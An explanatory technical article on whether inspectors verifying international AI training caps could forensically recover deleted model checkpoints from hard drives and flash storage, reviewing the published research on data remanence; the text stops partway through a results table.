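# Forensic recovery of deleted AI model weights and checkpoints from storage media

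## What inspectors would look for, and what deletion does

Forensic recovery of deleted model weights is the attempt to read a deleted copy of an AI model back from storage drives. Police laboratories do the same with deleted photographs and documents, but model files run to terabytes. The people attempting the recovery would be something like arms-control inspectors, checking compliance with international agreements that researchers have proposed to cap the size of AI training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists records of large training runs among the things that inspectors would examine inside a data center.

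Suppose inspectors reach a data center weeks or months after a run that they suspect broke such a cap, and the operator has deleted every saved copy of the model. What could the inspectors still find on the drives?

### What a training run saves

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who has both can run the model. Training adjusts the weights. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. The training software therefore saves the state of the run to durable storage at regular intervals, so that it can restart from the latest saved copy, called a checkpoint.

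Most of a checkpoint is data kept by the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how to adjust each weight. The chips do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A single training step changes a weight by so little that rounding to 16 bits would often lose the change, so the optimizer keeps a master copy at 32 bits, or four bytes. The most common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, also keep two four-byte running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the signals for which way to move the weight) and one of their squares. That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes per weight. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

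For a model with one trillion weights, the weights alone take up 2 TB and the full checkpoint about 14 TB. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model of this size, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights for a successor.

Checkpoint size varies with the training recipe. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers mainly used an optimizer called Muon, mentions a single running average per weight, which lowers the total to about 10 bytes per weight. Kimi K2's developers used a relative of Muon, so their checkpoints were probably nearer 10 TB than 14. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports a checkpoint of 166.7 billion weights that fills 1,863 GiB. This is 12 bytes per weight, which is what remains after leaving out the separate 16-bit copy. A finished model can also take up much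 less than two bytes per weight. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights come in a four-bit format, so they need only about 1.4 TB plus some overhead.

| What the file holds | Bytes per weight | Size at one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, four-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Weights only, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit weights, master copy, one running average | 10 | 10 TB |
| Master copy, two running averages | 12 | 12 TB |
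| 16-bit weights, master copy, two running averages | 14 | 14 TB |

The storage specialist Lockwood uses a rounder figure of 16 bytes per weight. Published totals for the same model can also differ. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives 15 TB for the "1T" model in its storage test, while slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB. The "1T" label is part of the problem, since the trade publication StorageReview describes that model as having 1.25 trillion weights. An inspector who knew only a file's size could conclude little from it, because 14 TB might be a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-weight model or just the 16-bit weights of a model seven times larger.

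A training run often saves both a checkpoint for resuming training and a separate copy of the weights for running the model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a 923 GB checkpoint and a copy of the weights of about 225 GB. The developers wrote the checkpoint to flash drives inside the training machines, not to the shared file system, so inspectors who searched only the shared file system would have missed it.

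A checkpoint also includes very small files that may be as useful to an inspector as the large ones. Sun and colleagues mention the user's settings, the training history and the current step. Tao and colleagues' checkpoints include counts of steps and tokens (the word fragments a model trains on), as well as a manifest of the training data. An inspector could use such figures to estimate the run's total computation, which many proposed caps would limit. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per token for each weight active on that token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

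### What deletion changes

The file system keeps a directory that links each file name to a record of where the file's data is stored. When the training software deletes a checkpoint file, the file system first removes its name. This does not always release the data, because one file can have several names. *FlashNext-RL* describes files that never change during a run, which the software writes once and then links into every later checkpoint. Deleting one of those checkpoints would leave the shared files intact as long as another link to them remained.

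Once no name points to a file, the file system marks its space as free but does not overwrite the data. Some file systems leave the record of the data's locations readable until they need the slot for another file, while others blank it immediately. This matters for checkpoints because a file of several terabytes may be stored in many separate pieces across a drive, and without the record an examiner has to work out their order from the contents.

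Next, the operating system may send the drive a TRIM or deallocate command listing the addresses that no longer hold needed data. Administrators can set the system to send it at each deletion, in periodic batches, or never. The physical storage changes later, when the drive erases or overwrites the old data.

A remnant is data that is still physically present after the file system or the drive treats it as gone, and forensic recovery is largely a search for remnants. Sanitization is the deliberate attempt to leave none that anyone could read. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. A drive sanitized well enough to stop a curious buyer can therefore still be readable in a laboratory. In the public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a range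 of effort from simple attempts at a keyboard to state-of-the-art laboratory work, and they assume that a nation-state could have the latter. Inspectors backed by several governments presumably could too.

How long a remnant lasts depends on the kind of drive. A hard drive stores bits as magnetized spots on spinning platters, and it normally writes new data for an address in the same place as the old. Deletion leaves the magnetic pattern alone. The remnant stays until the file system gives that space to another file and writes there, and until then an examiner can read it through the host interface, the ordinary read and write commands through which a computer uses a drive. (Some newer hard drives overlap their tracks to fit more data in. They move data around internally, so they are less predictable.)

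Flash drives store bits as electric charge in memory cells and cannot overwrite a cell in place. They write to empty pages and erase only in whole blocks of many pages. Firmware called the flash translation layer maps the addresses a computer uses to physical locations, which keep changing. A background process called garbage collection moves the data still in use out of a block and then erases the block. After the TRIM command marks addresses as deleted, many drives return zeros for them, although the old charge stays in the cells until the block is erased. An examiner who reads the chips directly might still find data that reads as zeros through the host interface. Flash drives also have more capacity than they advertise. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which a computer can address 900 GB, but user data may be anywhere in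 the 1,024 GB.

Large clusters put a parallel file system on top of all this. It spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of machines can use it at once. Some servers or drives hold the names and the layout, and others hold the data. StorageReview describes a benchmark system with 30 data servers that took in a simulated checkpoint of the 1.25-trillion-weight model in under 18 seconds. Multiplying the reported speed by the time gives about 16.7 TB, or some 560 GB per server if the load was even, and each server would split its share among its own drives. Deleting the file removes its entry in the layout, and the data servers then release their pieces, often somewhat later. Each piece then goes through the same stages as a deleted file on a single drive. No single drive ever held the whole model, so an inspector without the layout would have to work out how the pieces fit together.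 But traces of the model remain until all of its many drives have lost their share.

### Three possible findings

The best result for inspectors is usable recovery, which means getting back enough of a checkpoint, in the right order, to run or examine the model. Running a model does not require the optimizer state, so for the trillion-weight example the target is 2 TB rather than 14 TB. A full checkpoint that stores 14 bytes per weight holds the model twice, since rounding the master copy reproduces the 16-bit weights. Sun and colleagues note that training software typically saves the weights as one consolidated file, whereas each chip writes its own piece of the optimizer state. The weights file may therefore need the least reassembly. Tao and colleagues' software labels every saved chunk with its place in the whole, which would also help with reassembly if the labels survive.

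Recovering a usable model would prove that it had been on those drives and let inspectors count its weights and test its abilities. It would not prove that anyone had trained it there, because people routinely copy finished weights between sites. Optimizer state is better evidence of training. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, calls it essential for restarting training, and someone who only wants to use a model has no reason to keep it. Its presence suggests that the operator trained the model there or meant to continue training it, though they could also have copied a full checkpoint from elsewhere.

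An identifying fragment is a recovered piece too small to run but large enough to show that certain weights were stored. Even 4 KB can be enough, because a piece that size from a 16-bit weight file contains 2,048 weights, and two independent training runs would essentially never produce the same 2,048 values in the same order. But inspectors need something to compare the fragment with, such as a copy of the suspect model from another site, and they have to know which part of the model it came from. Developers often start from a published model and leave some of its layers unchanged, as *FlashNext-RL* did. A fragment from one of those layers would match the published model exactly and would prove only that somebody had downloaded that model.

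The weakest finding is a sign of erasure, meaning evidence that data or drives were removed but not of what they held. Examples include an empty drive slot, a nearly new file system on an old drive, or a log entry for a sanitize command. All of these have innocent explanations. Training software routinely deletes old checkpoints, and NIST's guidance advises organizations to sanitize drives before they leave the building. A sign of erasure becomes serious mainly when the operator had promised to keep the data, or when the erasure came just after an inspection was announced. Finding nothing is weaker still, and does not show that no run took place.

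### What the result depends on

Encryption probably matters most. If the cluster encrypted its checkpoints before writing them to the drives, every remnant at every layer is ciphertext. An examiner who has the key can proceed much as before. Otherwise, even an intact 14 TB file looks like random noise and matches nothing, so the examiner can neither recover usable weights nor identify fragments. An operator who destroys the key therefore doesn't need to erase anything else.

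What inspectors can recover also depends on the access they are allowed. Through the host interface of a running machine, they can read a hard drive's free space, but on a flash drive they may get only zeros. Removing the chips and reading them directly gives access to more data, but it ruins the drive and may expose unrelated secrets. A government might well allow inspectors to use the host interface but refuse to let them remove the chips.

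The amount of data written since the deletion matters more than the time elapsed. NVIDIA gives 782 GB for a checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model and calculates that saving one every 30 minutes writes 1.13 PB in a month. At the same pace, the trillion-weight model would produce 672 TB a day. The benchmark system that StorageReview describes has about 866 TB of usable space, which would fill in about 31 hours, so its operator would have to delete and overwrite old checkpoints throughout the run. The last few checkpoints therefore have the best chance of leaving remnants. Drives left unpowered for months after the run may keep more of these remnants than drives immediately reused for a day of training. Flash drives that are powered but idle fall in between, because garbage collection can continue on them.

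Inspectors' work is also easier if the operator hands over keys, explains how the file system laid out its files and leaves the machines alone until they are done. A hostile operator can refuse to do any of this. Wasil and colleagues note that on-site inspections may depend on the permission of the state under suspicion. They also propose challenge inspections, which come at short notice and would leave less time for erasure. Even then, the surviving records may have been falsified. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to evade a data center inspection, and an operator could just as easily alter the token count in a checkpoint.

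## Laboratory tests on hard drives

Deleting a checkpoint from a hard drive doesn't erase its magnetic pattern, so most of the research is about whether anyone can read old data after it has been overwritten. The published experiments give very little support to the belief, widespread for years, that an intelligence agency with a good microscope could do this.

### How a hard drive stores a bit

Each platter in a hard drive carries a thin magnetic film made of tiny grains. As the platter spins, a write head floating a few nanometers above it magnetizes the grains in one direction or the other, forming a ring-shaped track. In the simplest scheme, a reversal of direction along the track stands for a 1 and no reversal stands for a 0. Early drives magnetized the film parallel to its surface. From about 2005, manufacturers moved to perpendicular recording, which packs the bits closer together.

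Before writing a file to the platter, a hard drive scrambles the data, adds error-correcting codes and re-encodes the result to suit the magnetic film, so the pattern on the platter is not a bit-for-bit copy of the file. The drive writes whole sectors, which hold 512 bytes of user data on older drives and 4 KB on newer ones. Manufacturers keep the details of the encoding secret, so an examiner who images a bare platter needs their help, or a lot of reverse engineering, to turn the image into a file.

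A working drive can still read a deleted file, because it decodes any sector that the file system has not reused. Data may also be recoverable from a drive that is beyond repair. *Forensic recovery of hard disk data by using the spin-stand imaging technique* (Tse, Krafft and colleagues, 2005) describes a method in which the examiner mounts the bare platter on a spin stand, a test bench that rotates it under a separate read head. According to Kanekal (2013), in *Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, this technique accurately recovered a JPEG picture from a 3 GB drive made in 1997, but the picture had not been overwritten.

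### Gutmann's argument

The belief that overwritten data can be read comes largely from Peter Gutmann's 1996 paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*. Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argued that overwriting leaves magnetic remanence, a residue of the earlier magnetization.

Part of the argument for recovering overwritten data is that a write head does not flip every grain, so the old bit slightly changes the signal strength of the new one. In Gutmann's illustration, writing a 1 over a 0 gives about 0.95, while writing a 1 over a 1 gives about 1.05. The drive reads both as 1. An examiner could record the raw signal with a good oscilloscope and subtract the ideal signal for the current data, which would leave a faint version of the old data.

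Gutmann also noted that a strip of the old track can survive beside the new one, because a head never follows exactly the same path twice. The drive's own head is too wide to pick out the strip, but a magnetic force microscope might. This instrument moves a tiny magnetic tip across the surface and builds an image from the force on the tip at each point. Gomez, Adly and colleagues had used a related microscope on commercial disks and found that parts of the old data remained (*Magnetic force scanning tunneling microscope imaging of overwritten data*, 1992).

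Gutmann concluded that each track "contains an image of everything ever written to it", with older layers progressively fainter. His proposed sequence of 35 overwriting passes, most designed for particular encodings, became one of the best-known methods for wiping a drive.

In *Destroying confidential information from database*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2009) explained that he wrote the paper in 1995 about drive technology from the early 1990s, with some from the late 1980s. The densest drives in the paper had about 6,700 tracks per inch, or one every 3.8 micrometers. By 2009, tracks were about 80 nanometers wide, nearly fifty times narrower.

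Even in 1996, Gutmann expected overwritten data to be harder to read on the newest drives because they used a method called PRML (partial response, maximum likelihood). A PRML drive works out which sequence of bits most probably produced a blurred signal, instead of detecting each magnetic reversal separately. Gutmann recommended simply overwriting these drives with random data.

Gutmann later added epilogues to the paper, and the 2009 message quotes them. In them, he compares the 35-pass recipe to a "voodoo incantation" and calls it pointless for any drive, because no single drive uses all the encodings it targets. He also says that recovery from recent drives is unlikely, "except perhaps a single level via basic error-cancelling techniques". That exception would cover a checkpoint overwritten once, but he cites no experiment to support it.

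His other reassurance doesn't apply to model weights. He says nobody could find the traces of a 10 KB secret among 80 GB of other erased traces, but a checkpoint may occupy a large part of every drive it is stored on, so an examiner who could read the erased traces would hardly need to search.

### What examiners have actually read

Daniel Feenberg of the US National Bureau of Economic Research read many of Gutmann's references and reports in *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* (2003, later revised) that none of them described recovering sensitive information. Most of the microscope work was meant to improve the design of drive heads. Two papers had pictures of overwritten bits, one showing six bits and the other eight, and neither was fully legible.

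Feenberg adds the physical objection that microscope images don't show the order in which the drive wrote the patterns. Data written to the track before the wanted data therefore interferes with recovery as much as data written after it. He also cites storage engineer Charles Sobey's estimate that scanning a single platter would take more than a year and produce tens of terabytes of images.

Feenberg's search could not rule out a secret capability, and Gutmann asserted, without giving a reference, that intelligence agencies were skilled at such recovery. But agencies have to work with the same tracks as everyone else. In *Spin-stand imaging of overwritten data and its comparison with magnetic force microscopy*, Mayergoyz, Tse and colleagues (2001) imaged old patterns where the new writing was 70 to 300 nanometers out of line with the old. Even the smallest of these offsets is almost the full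 width of a 2009 track, so a drive whose head strayed that far would also ruin the neighboring track.

Drives are also designed to prevent such straying. Kaleron's *Throwing Gutmann's algorithm into the trash*, a critique by a data-recovery specialist, explains that position markers, typically more than 100 per track, let the drive keep correcting the head's path. It adds that nobody has demonstrated a practical recovery from track edges, even on drives from the early 1990s.

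Kanekal's experiment shows how hard microscope recovery is even without overwriting. The US Department of Defense funded the work, and the drive maker Seagate prepared a drive with a known 256-bit pattern repeated along its tracks. Seagate bypassed the usual scrambling and error correction so that Kanekal could compare the recovered bits directly with those on the disk. The microscope took images up to 10 micrometers long, and software stitched them together, separated the tracks and estimated the bits.

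Across 18 repetitions of the pattern, between 5% and 50% of the bits were read incorrectly, with an average of about 26%. Many of the errors occurred because the software inserted or dropped a bit, which shifted everything after it, so better software might lower the error rate considerably. However, the test read current data at full strength, and the signal from overwritten data would be far fainter.

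### The odds for one bit and one weight

The best-known direct test of overwriting is Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar's *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008). They used a magnetic force microscope to look for traces of the previous magnetization on the platters. Gutmann objected that their drives used PRML, whereas his 1996 paper was mainly about older designs. That may be a fair defense of his paper, but it is little help to an inspector, whose drives will be even newer than the ones they tested.

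The figure usually quoted from the experiment is a 56% chance of correctly reading an overwritten bit on a drive that had been in ordinary use, compared with 50% by guessing. If errors on different bits are independent, the chance of reading a whole byte correctly is 0.56⁸, or about 1%.

The information gained can be calculated too. If a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reading is correct with probability p, each reading supplies

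1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 0.56 this comes to 0.0104, about a hundredth of a bit.

| Item read | Chance of a fully correct reading | Chance by guessing | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 56% | 50% | 0.01 bit |
| One byte | 0.97% | 0.39% | 0.08 bit |
| One 16-bit weight | 1 in 10,700 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.17 bit |

On average, seven of a weight's 16 bits would be wrong. Some of the 16 bits set the number's scale, so a single error there can change the weight by orders of magnitude. By this estimate, about 94 million weights in a trillion-weight model would be recovered correctly, but the examiner could not tell which ones. Feenberg drew a similar conclusion from the paper's results for text, writing that an occasional word might be recovered out of thousands, but most of the apparent words would be spurious.

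Identifying a fragment might be less hopeless, at least in theory, if inspectors have a copy of the suspect model and know which part of it a 4 KB sector used to hold. The sector contains 32,768 bits. Readings that are 56% accurate would match the copy on about 18,350 of them. Readings from a sector that had held an unrelated model would match on about 16,384, give or take 90, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

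In practice, the examiner would have to reproduce the drive's scrambling and encoding, and a few inserted or dropped bits like Kanekal's could spoil the comparison. The calculation also assumes that the 56% figure holds on a modern drive, which is doubtful. Nobody appears to have tried the method, so for now it is a research idea that inspectors could not rely on.

### Old data that overwriting misses

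Inspectors are more likely to recover data from sectors that overwriting missed. When part of a platter becomes unreliable, the drive retires the affected sectors and redirects their addresses to spares. Ordinary write commands then go to the spares, so the old contents remain in the retired sectors. Gutmann described this problem in 1996, and it still exists.

One retired 4 KB sector would be large enough to hold an identifying fragment. But the drive must have retired the sector while it held checkpoint data, and the defect may have damaged those data. Reading the sector also requires commands specific to the drive's manufacturer or model. Kanekal notes that a drive's built-in Secure Erase command, unlike ordinary overwriting, is designed to erase retired sectors too.

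An unfinished wipe could leave much more data. A 20 TB drive that writes 250 MB per second needs about 22 hours to overwrite itself once. Wiping many drives in parallel does not shorten the time for each one, so inspectors who arrived after 11 hours could find roughly half of every drive not yet overwritten.

Software can also miss areas while reporting success. A common way to wipe deleted files without disturbing the others is to create one huge file that fills all the free space. Garfinkel and Malan (2006) tested this method on several operating systems in *One Big File Is Not Enough*. The method overwrote the deleted file data on three of the file systems they tried but not on three others, including two from the Ext family that Linux uses. In one case it missed as much as 60 MB of a 488 MB device, about 12%. The devices were small and the file systems old, so the percentage is a poor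 guide to modern storage servers, but the same basic problem could occur on them.

Shingled drives have overlapping tracks, so rewriting one track would damage the next. Many of these drives instead write new data elsewhere and update an internal map, much as a flash drive does. When a program overwrites an address, the old version may survive in a place that no address now points to. Kaleron warns of this, but the article gives no measurements of how much data survives or for how long. On some shingled drives, the host computer decides where to put data, so the operator's software would determine what survives.

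The overlap also removes one of Gutmann's two ways of recovering data. Each new track covers part of the previous one, leaving little or nothing of the edge strip where he expected to find old data. A shingled drive's firmware is a much more promising place for an inspector to look than its track edges.

### Heat-assisted drives

The newest high-capacity drives use heat-assisted recording. Their platters have an iron-platinum film that is much harder to remagnetize than older films. According to Kaleron, reversing its magnetization takes a field of about 6 tesla, compared with about 0.5 tesla for the usual cobalt alloys. A write head produces little more than 2 tesla, so the drive briefly heats each spot to near its Curie point, the temperature at which the material loses its magnetization. The head can then magnetize the spot in a new direction as it cools.

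Heat-assisted recording probably makes overwriting more thorough at the center of a track, since the heat disrupts the old pattern before the head writes the new one. The effect at the track's edges, where the film gets only partly hot, is harder to predict. The film strongly resists magnetic change when cool, so these drives are also harder to erase with an external magnet.

Magnetic force microscopes can image this kind of material, and *2024 Roadmap on Magnetic Microscopy Techniques and Their Applications in Materials Science* (2024) calls them essential to the development of heat-assisted recording. Their resolution is a problem, however. *Nanoscale Magnetic Domain Memory* (2020) gives a limit of about 20 to 25 nanometers, and bits were already only about 15 nanometers long in 2009. For heat-assisted drives, *Magnetic media destruction question* (Dušátko, 2026) gives a rough range of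 5 to 50 nanometers.

No one seems to have published a test of recovering overwritten data from a heat-assisted drive. Kaleron says that interest in this kind of research largely disappeared after the 2008 experiment, well before such drives reached the market. Gutmann wrote in the same 2026 discussion that he had "no idea what the story is with current drives".

If an operator only deleted a checkpoint from a hard drive, inspectors have a good chance of recovering it, because ordinary equipment can read every sector that has not been reused. After the drive has physically overwritten a sector even once, inspectors should expect to recover no weights from it. An intelligence agency might conceivably do better, but other governments could not check the result unless the agency revealed its method, which it may well prefer to keep secret.

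## Laboratory tests on flash drives

Overwriting a sector on a flash drive can leave the old data intact because the drive writes the new version somewhere else, whereas a single overwrite on a hard drive leaves inspectors with almost nothing to recover. Researchers have read this leftover data directly from flash chips with a circuit board that cost $1,000 to build. However, as long as a flash drive has power, it can keep erasing old data to make room for new data, even without a sanitize command.

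### Pages, blocks and the map between them

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons. The more electrons the layer holds, the higher the cell's threshold voltage, the voltage needed to make the transistor conduct. To read a cell, the chip applies a reference voltage. An empty cell conducts and counts as a 1, while a charged cell does not and counts as a 0. One-bit cells (SLC) need only these two charge levels. Two-bit cells (MLC) need four, three-bit cells (TLC) eight and four-bit cells (QLC) sixteen, all within about the same voltage range.

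Chips read and write one page at a time. A page in a current chip typically holds 16 KB, or about 8,000 weights at 16 bits each, so the 2 TB model from the earlier example would fill about 122 million pages. Writing can only add charge, so it can turn a 1 into a 0 but not the reverse. To restore the 1s, the chip must erase a whole block of hundreds or thousands of pages.

Erasing also wears out the cells. Buddhanoy's doctoral dissertation, *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (2026), gives the rated life of one 64-layer chip as 3,000 cycles of writing and erasing. If a drive kept every address in a fixed place, a file that changed once a minute would wear out its block in about two days. The flash translation layer therefore spreads writes over all the blocks so that none wears out early, which is called wear leveling. It has room to do this because of over-provisioning, the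 spare blocks that the computer cannot address.

Suppose address 5,000 points to page 7 of block 12, and a program overwrites that address. The drive cannot rewrite page 7 without erasing all of block 12, so it writes the new data to an empty page in block 40. It then changes its map so that address 5,000 points to the new page, and marks the old page as invalid. The program reads the new data back from address 5,000 and reports that the overwrite worked. The old data is still in page 7, but no address points to it, so no ordinary read command can reach it.

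The old data stays in block 12 until garbage collection moves the pages still in use out of it and erases the block. This copying can also leave remnants, because if the computer later overwrites a page that was moved, both the original and the moved copy may remain on the chips for a while.

Flash drives delay erasing blocks because the process takes time and causes wear. Buddhanoy notes that blocks have grown with each generation of chips, so a drive has to move more pages before each erase. This is another reason to delay erasing, which gives inspectors more time to recover deleted data.

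### What Wei and colleagues found on the chips

Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), measured how much data remains on whole drives after wiping. They filled drives with a recognizable pattern, tried to wipe it, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly, bypassing the translation layer. The 88-byte pattern appeared five times in every 512-byte sector and included a sequence number, a checksum and an identifier for the file or overwriting pass it came from. This design let software recognize surviving pieces even when a drive had put odd and even bytes on different chips or inverted the data.

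Model weights contain no such markers, but the drive may store some. Wei and colleagues describe a translation layer that writes each page's logical address beside the data so that the drive can rebuild its map at startup. If a real drive does the same, an examiner could use those addresses to put the pages of a checkpoint back in order.

The researchers first tested the erase command built into the drives. Eight of the 12 drives reported that they supported it. One encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. Four erased reliably. Two had a bug that made them erase only the first address unless their firmware had recently restarted, though they correctly reported the failure. The last drive reported success, but all its data was still there and the computer could still open its file system.

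The count of four successes is slightly uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists three of those four drives as encrypting their data. Encryption could have hidden the planted pattern whether or not the erase worked.

The researchers next overwrote whole drives through the host interface. Two passes were usually enough, because the second reached the spare blocks that the first had missed. One drive still held about 1 GB of old data, roughly 1% of the total, after 20 passes. On another, a commercial four-pass program left one copy of the test pattern.

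Overwriting a single file, rather than the whole drive, worked much worse. Wei and colleagues filled a series of 1 GB files with different patterns and tried 13 published methods on them, along with commercial software. Every method failed in at least some runs. They reported that 4% to 75% of a file's contents remained on the SATA drives (SATA was then the usual connection for internal drives), although their table lists some runs as low as 0.01%. These figures are minimums because the researchers tested several methods on each drive to save on hardware, so a later method could destroy data that an earlier one had left.

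The results for ordinary deletion are more relevant to checkpoints, because training software normally deletes old copies this way. Ordinary deletion left between 4.3% and 91.3% of the file on the SATA drives and 99.4% on a USB device. This range is too wide for an inspector to predict how much of a deleted file will remain on a particular drive.

After deleting thousands of small files from a drive and overwriting the free space 100 times, the researchers still found 79% to 87% of the deleted data. Perhaps the drive kept reusing the same few blocks and did not erase those that also held files still in use.

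In a separate test, the researchers wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found as many as 16 old copies of some of them. These results were possible because the drives had 6% to 25% more physical flash than their advertised capacity. On a 1 TB drive, that would be 60 to 250 GB that the computer could not access, enough to hold a sizable share of one server's part of a checkpoint.

Finally, the researchers put seven flash chips in a degausser, a machine that wipes magnetic media with a strong field. The degausser had been evaluated for the US National Security Agency and could thoroughly erase a modern hard drive. The data on all seven chips survived. Flash drives, both new ones and those from 2011, store data as electric charge, so there is no magnetic pattern to remove. An operator who degaussed a mixed pile of drives could destroy the hard drives and leave the flash readable.

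Other results depend more on the drives of the time. The erase failures came from firmware bugs, and a drive's age is a poor guide to whether its firmware has similar ones. None of the 12 devices supported the newer block-erase command, which was still in a draft standard. The chips had a single layer of cells, whereas those in Buddhanoy's tests have up to 176. Most importantly, many of the drives stored data unencrypted, and Wei and colleagues' statement that recovery "is not difficult" applies only to such drives.

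### Drives with and without TRIM

The TRIM command was also still in draft form in 2011. Wei and colleagues note in a footnote that it has no reliable effect on data security, which is correct because the command only identifies data that is no longer needed and does not order the drive to destroy it. However, TRIM greatly affects what an inspector can see and how long the data is likely to last.

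Without TRIM, the drive gets no signal when the computer deletes a file, so it continues to treat the file's pages as current data and even copies them to new blocks during garbage collection. An examiner can read the pages through the host interface, much as on a hard drive, until the file system gives their addresses to another file. The old pages then become invalid, and only chip-level reading can recover them.

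With TRIM, the pages become invalid as soon as the drive processes the command. The drive removes the addresses from its map or marks them as empty, so many drives can return zeros without reading the cells. An image taken through the host interface can then show an empty drive while the chips still hold most of a checkpoint. If the system sends the command in batches, inspectors who arrive before the next batch would find the deleted data easier to read.

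How long the invalid pages last depends mainly on how much the computer writes. The drive in the earlier example has 1,024 GB of flash, of which the computer can address 900 GB. If that drive is full and the operator deletes 400 GB of checkpoint data with TRIM active, the drive has about 524 GB of flash it can reuse. At a steady 1 GB per second, new data would fill that space in under nine minutes. Some old pages would probably survive longer, in blocks that also hold current data, but a busy training cluster could remove most of the checkpoint before anyone had time to shut it down.

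An idle drive is harder to predict. According to Wei and colleagues, the translation layer keeps a pool of erased blocks and refills it during quiet periods. It might stop once the pool is full, leaving the remaining invalid pages in place, or continue until none are left. The manufacturer decides which, and a firmware update could change it.

Large files may disappear faster than small ones. A multi-gigabyte checkpoint can fill entire blocks, and after it is deleted the drive can erase those blocks without moving any data first. The small files that record the training settings and token counts are more likely to share blocks with unrelated data that the drive still needs. An inspector might therefore find old copies of these records after the weights are gone, and these would be enough to estimate the size of the training run.

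There is little laboratory evidence on how much of a terabyte-sized file remains in a data-center drive an hour, a day and a week after TRIM, which is what an inspector would most like to know. Wei and colleagues used SATA and USB devices and did not separate their deletion results by whether TRIM was active. The later studies used bare chips with no translation layer, so they involved no garbage collection. None of these experiments tested an NVMe drive, although most data-center drives now use that interface.

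### Traces below the digital level

Garbage collection ends with a block erase, which sets every cell to 1. The chip outputs only 0s and 1s, but the charge in a cell varies continuously, so two cells that both read as 0 can have slightly different threshold voltages. The difference may depend on what the cells held before.

Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, used this to attack scrubbing, which Wei and colleagues had proposed as a way to wipe a single page without erasing its block. In scrubbing, the drive adds charge to every cell that still holds a 1, so that the whole page reads as 0.

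Scrubbing is weak because the 0s it leaves differ in age. Cells that held a 0 all along have been losing charge since the drive first wrote them, while those that held a 1 have just been charged. Hasan and Ray interrupted a block erase partway through. The older, weaker 0s turned into 1s first, which reproduced the original data with its 0s and 1s swapped.

The researchers stored a black-and-white picture on chips that hold one bit per cell and baked them for three hours at 120 °C to imitate long storage. After scrubbing the data, they recovered 77.5% of the bits correctly from a Toshiba chip and 53.7% from a Micron chip. Guessing would get about 50%, so the Micron result was barely better than chance. The method failed on two other chips, one from Samsung and one from Micron, because they finished erasing before the equipment could interrupt them. The paper says scrubbed data can be "partially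 or completely recoverable", but none of its measurements comes near complete recovery.

Scrubbing is also hard to use on newer chips, whose cells store several bits. Each cell belongs to several pages, so wiping one page can damage another. *Instant Data Sanitization on Multi-Level-Cell NAND Flash Memory* (Raquibuzzaman, Buddhanoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that avoids this damage in two-bit cells and reports that it leaves no trace of the data, even in the threshold voltages.

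Overwriting a page on a stacked chip can also damage neighboring pages, because pages in the same layer share wiring. Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025) tested this on 64-layer chips in *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*. On three-bit chips, the median error rate in pages that should have stayed intact rose to about 5% or 13%, depending on the type of cell, while error correction already struggles at around 1%. Buddhanoy and colleagues propose a gentler overwrite that keeps the median below 0.8% but only has to wipe more than 90% of the target page.

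In all these tests, the target page looked clean after a full overwrite. Hasan and Ray's pages also looked clean before the two researchers interrupted the erase, so a clean reading alone does not show that the older charge differences are gone. The damage to neighboring pages is more useful to inspectors, because it makes drives less likely to scrub deleted pages one by one and more likely to leave them until a block erase.

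### Data that survives a block erase

Buddhanoy's dissertation examines whether even a block erase removes all data. This depends partly on how the chip stores charge. Floating-gate cells each have a separate conductive island, while charge-trap cells share a continuous layer of silicon nitride. The industry is moving toward charge-trap cells.

Erasing a charge-trap chip puts positive charges into the nitride layer. In cells left empty to represent 1s, these charges slowly drift sideways and collect between the cells, where the next erase fails to remove them. To detect these leftover charges, Buddhanoy programs every cell in the erased page to 0 and bakes the chip for an hour at up to 150 °C. Cells that used to hold a 1 lose their new charge faster, so reading the page with a shifted reference voltage separates many of them from the cells that used to hold a 0.

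Data leaves a different trace in floating-gate chips. Repeated use breaks chemical bonds in the insulating oxide, and while data sits on the chip, some of these bonds re-form only in cells that hold a 0. The same baking and reading procedure reveals the difference but works well only on heavily worn chips.

The table below gives the main results from both studies. The last column shows the chance of reading all 16 bits of a weight correctly, calculated as for hard drives. Guessing would again succeed 1 time in 65,536.

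| Study and chip | How the data was wiped | Bits correct | 16-bit weight fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Ray: Toshiba, one-bit | Page scrubbed | 77.5% | 1 in 59 |
| Hasan and Ray: Micron, one-bit | Page scrubbed | 53.7% | 1 in 21,000 |
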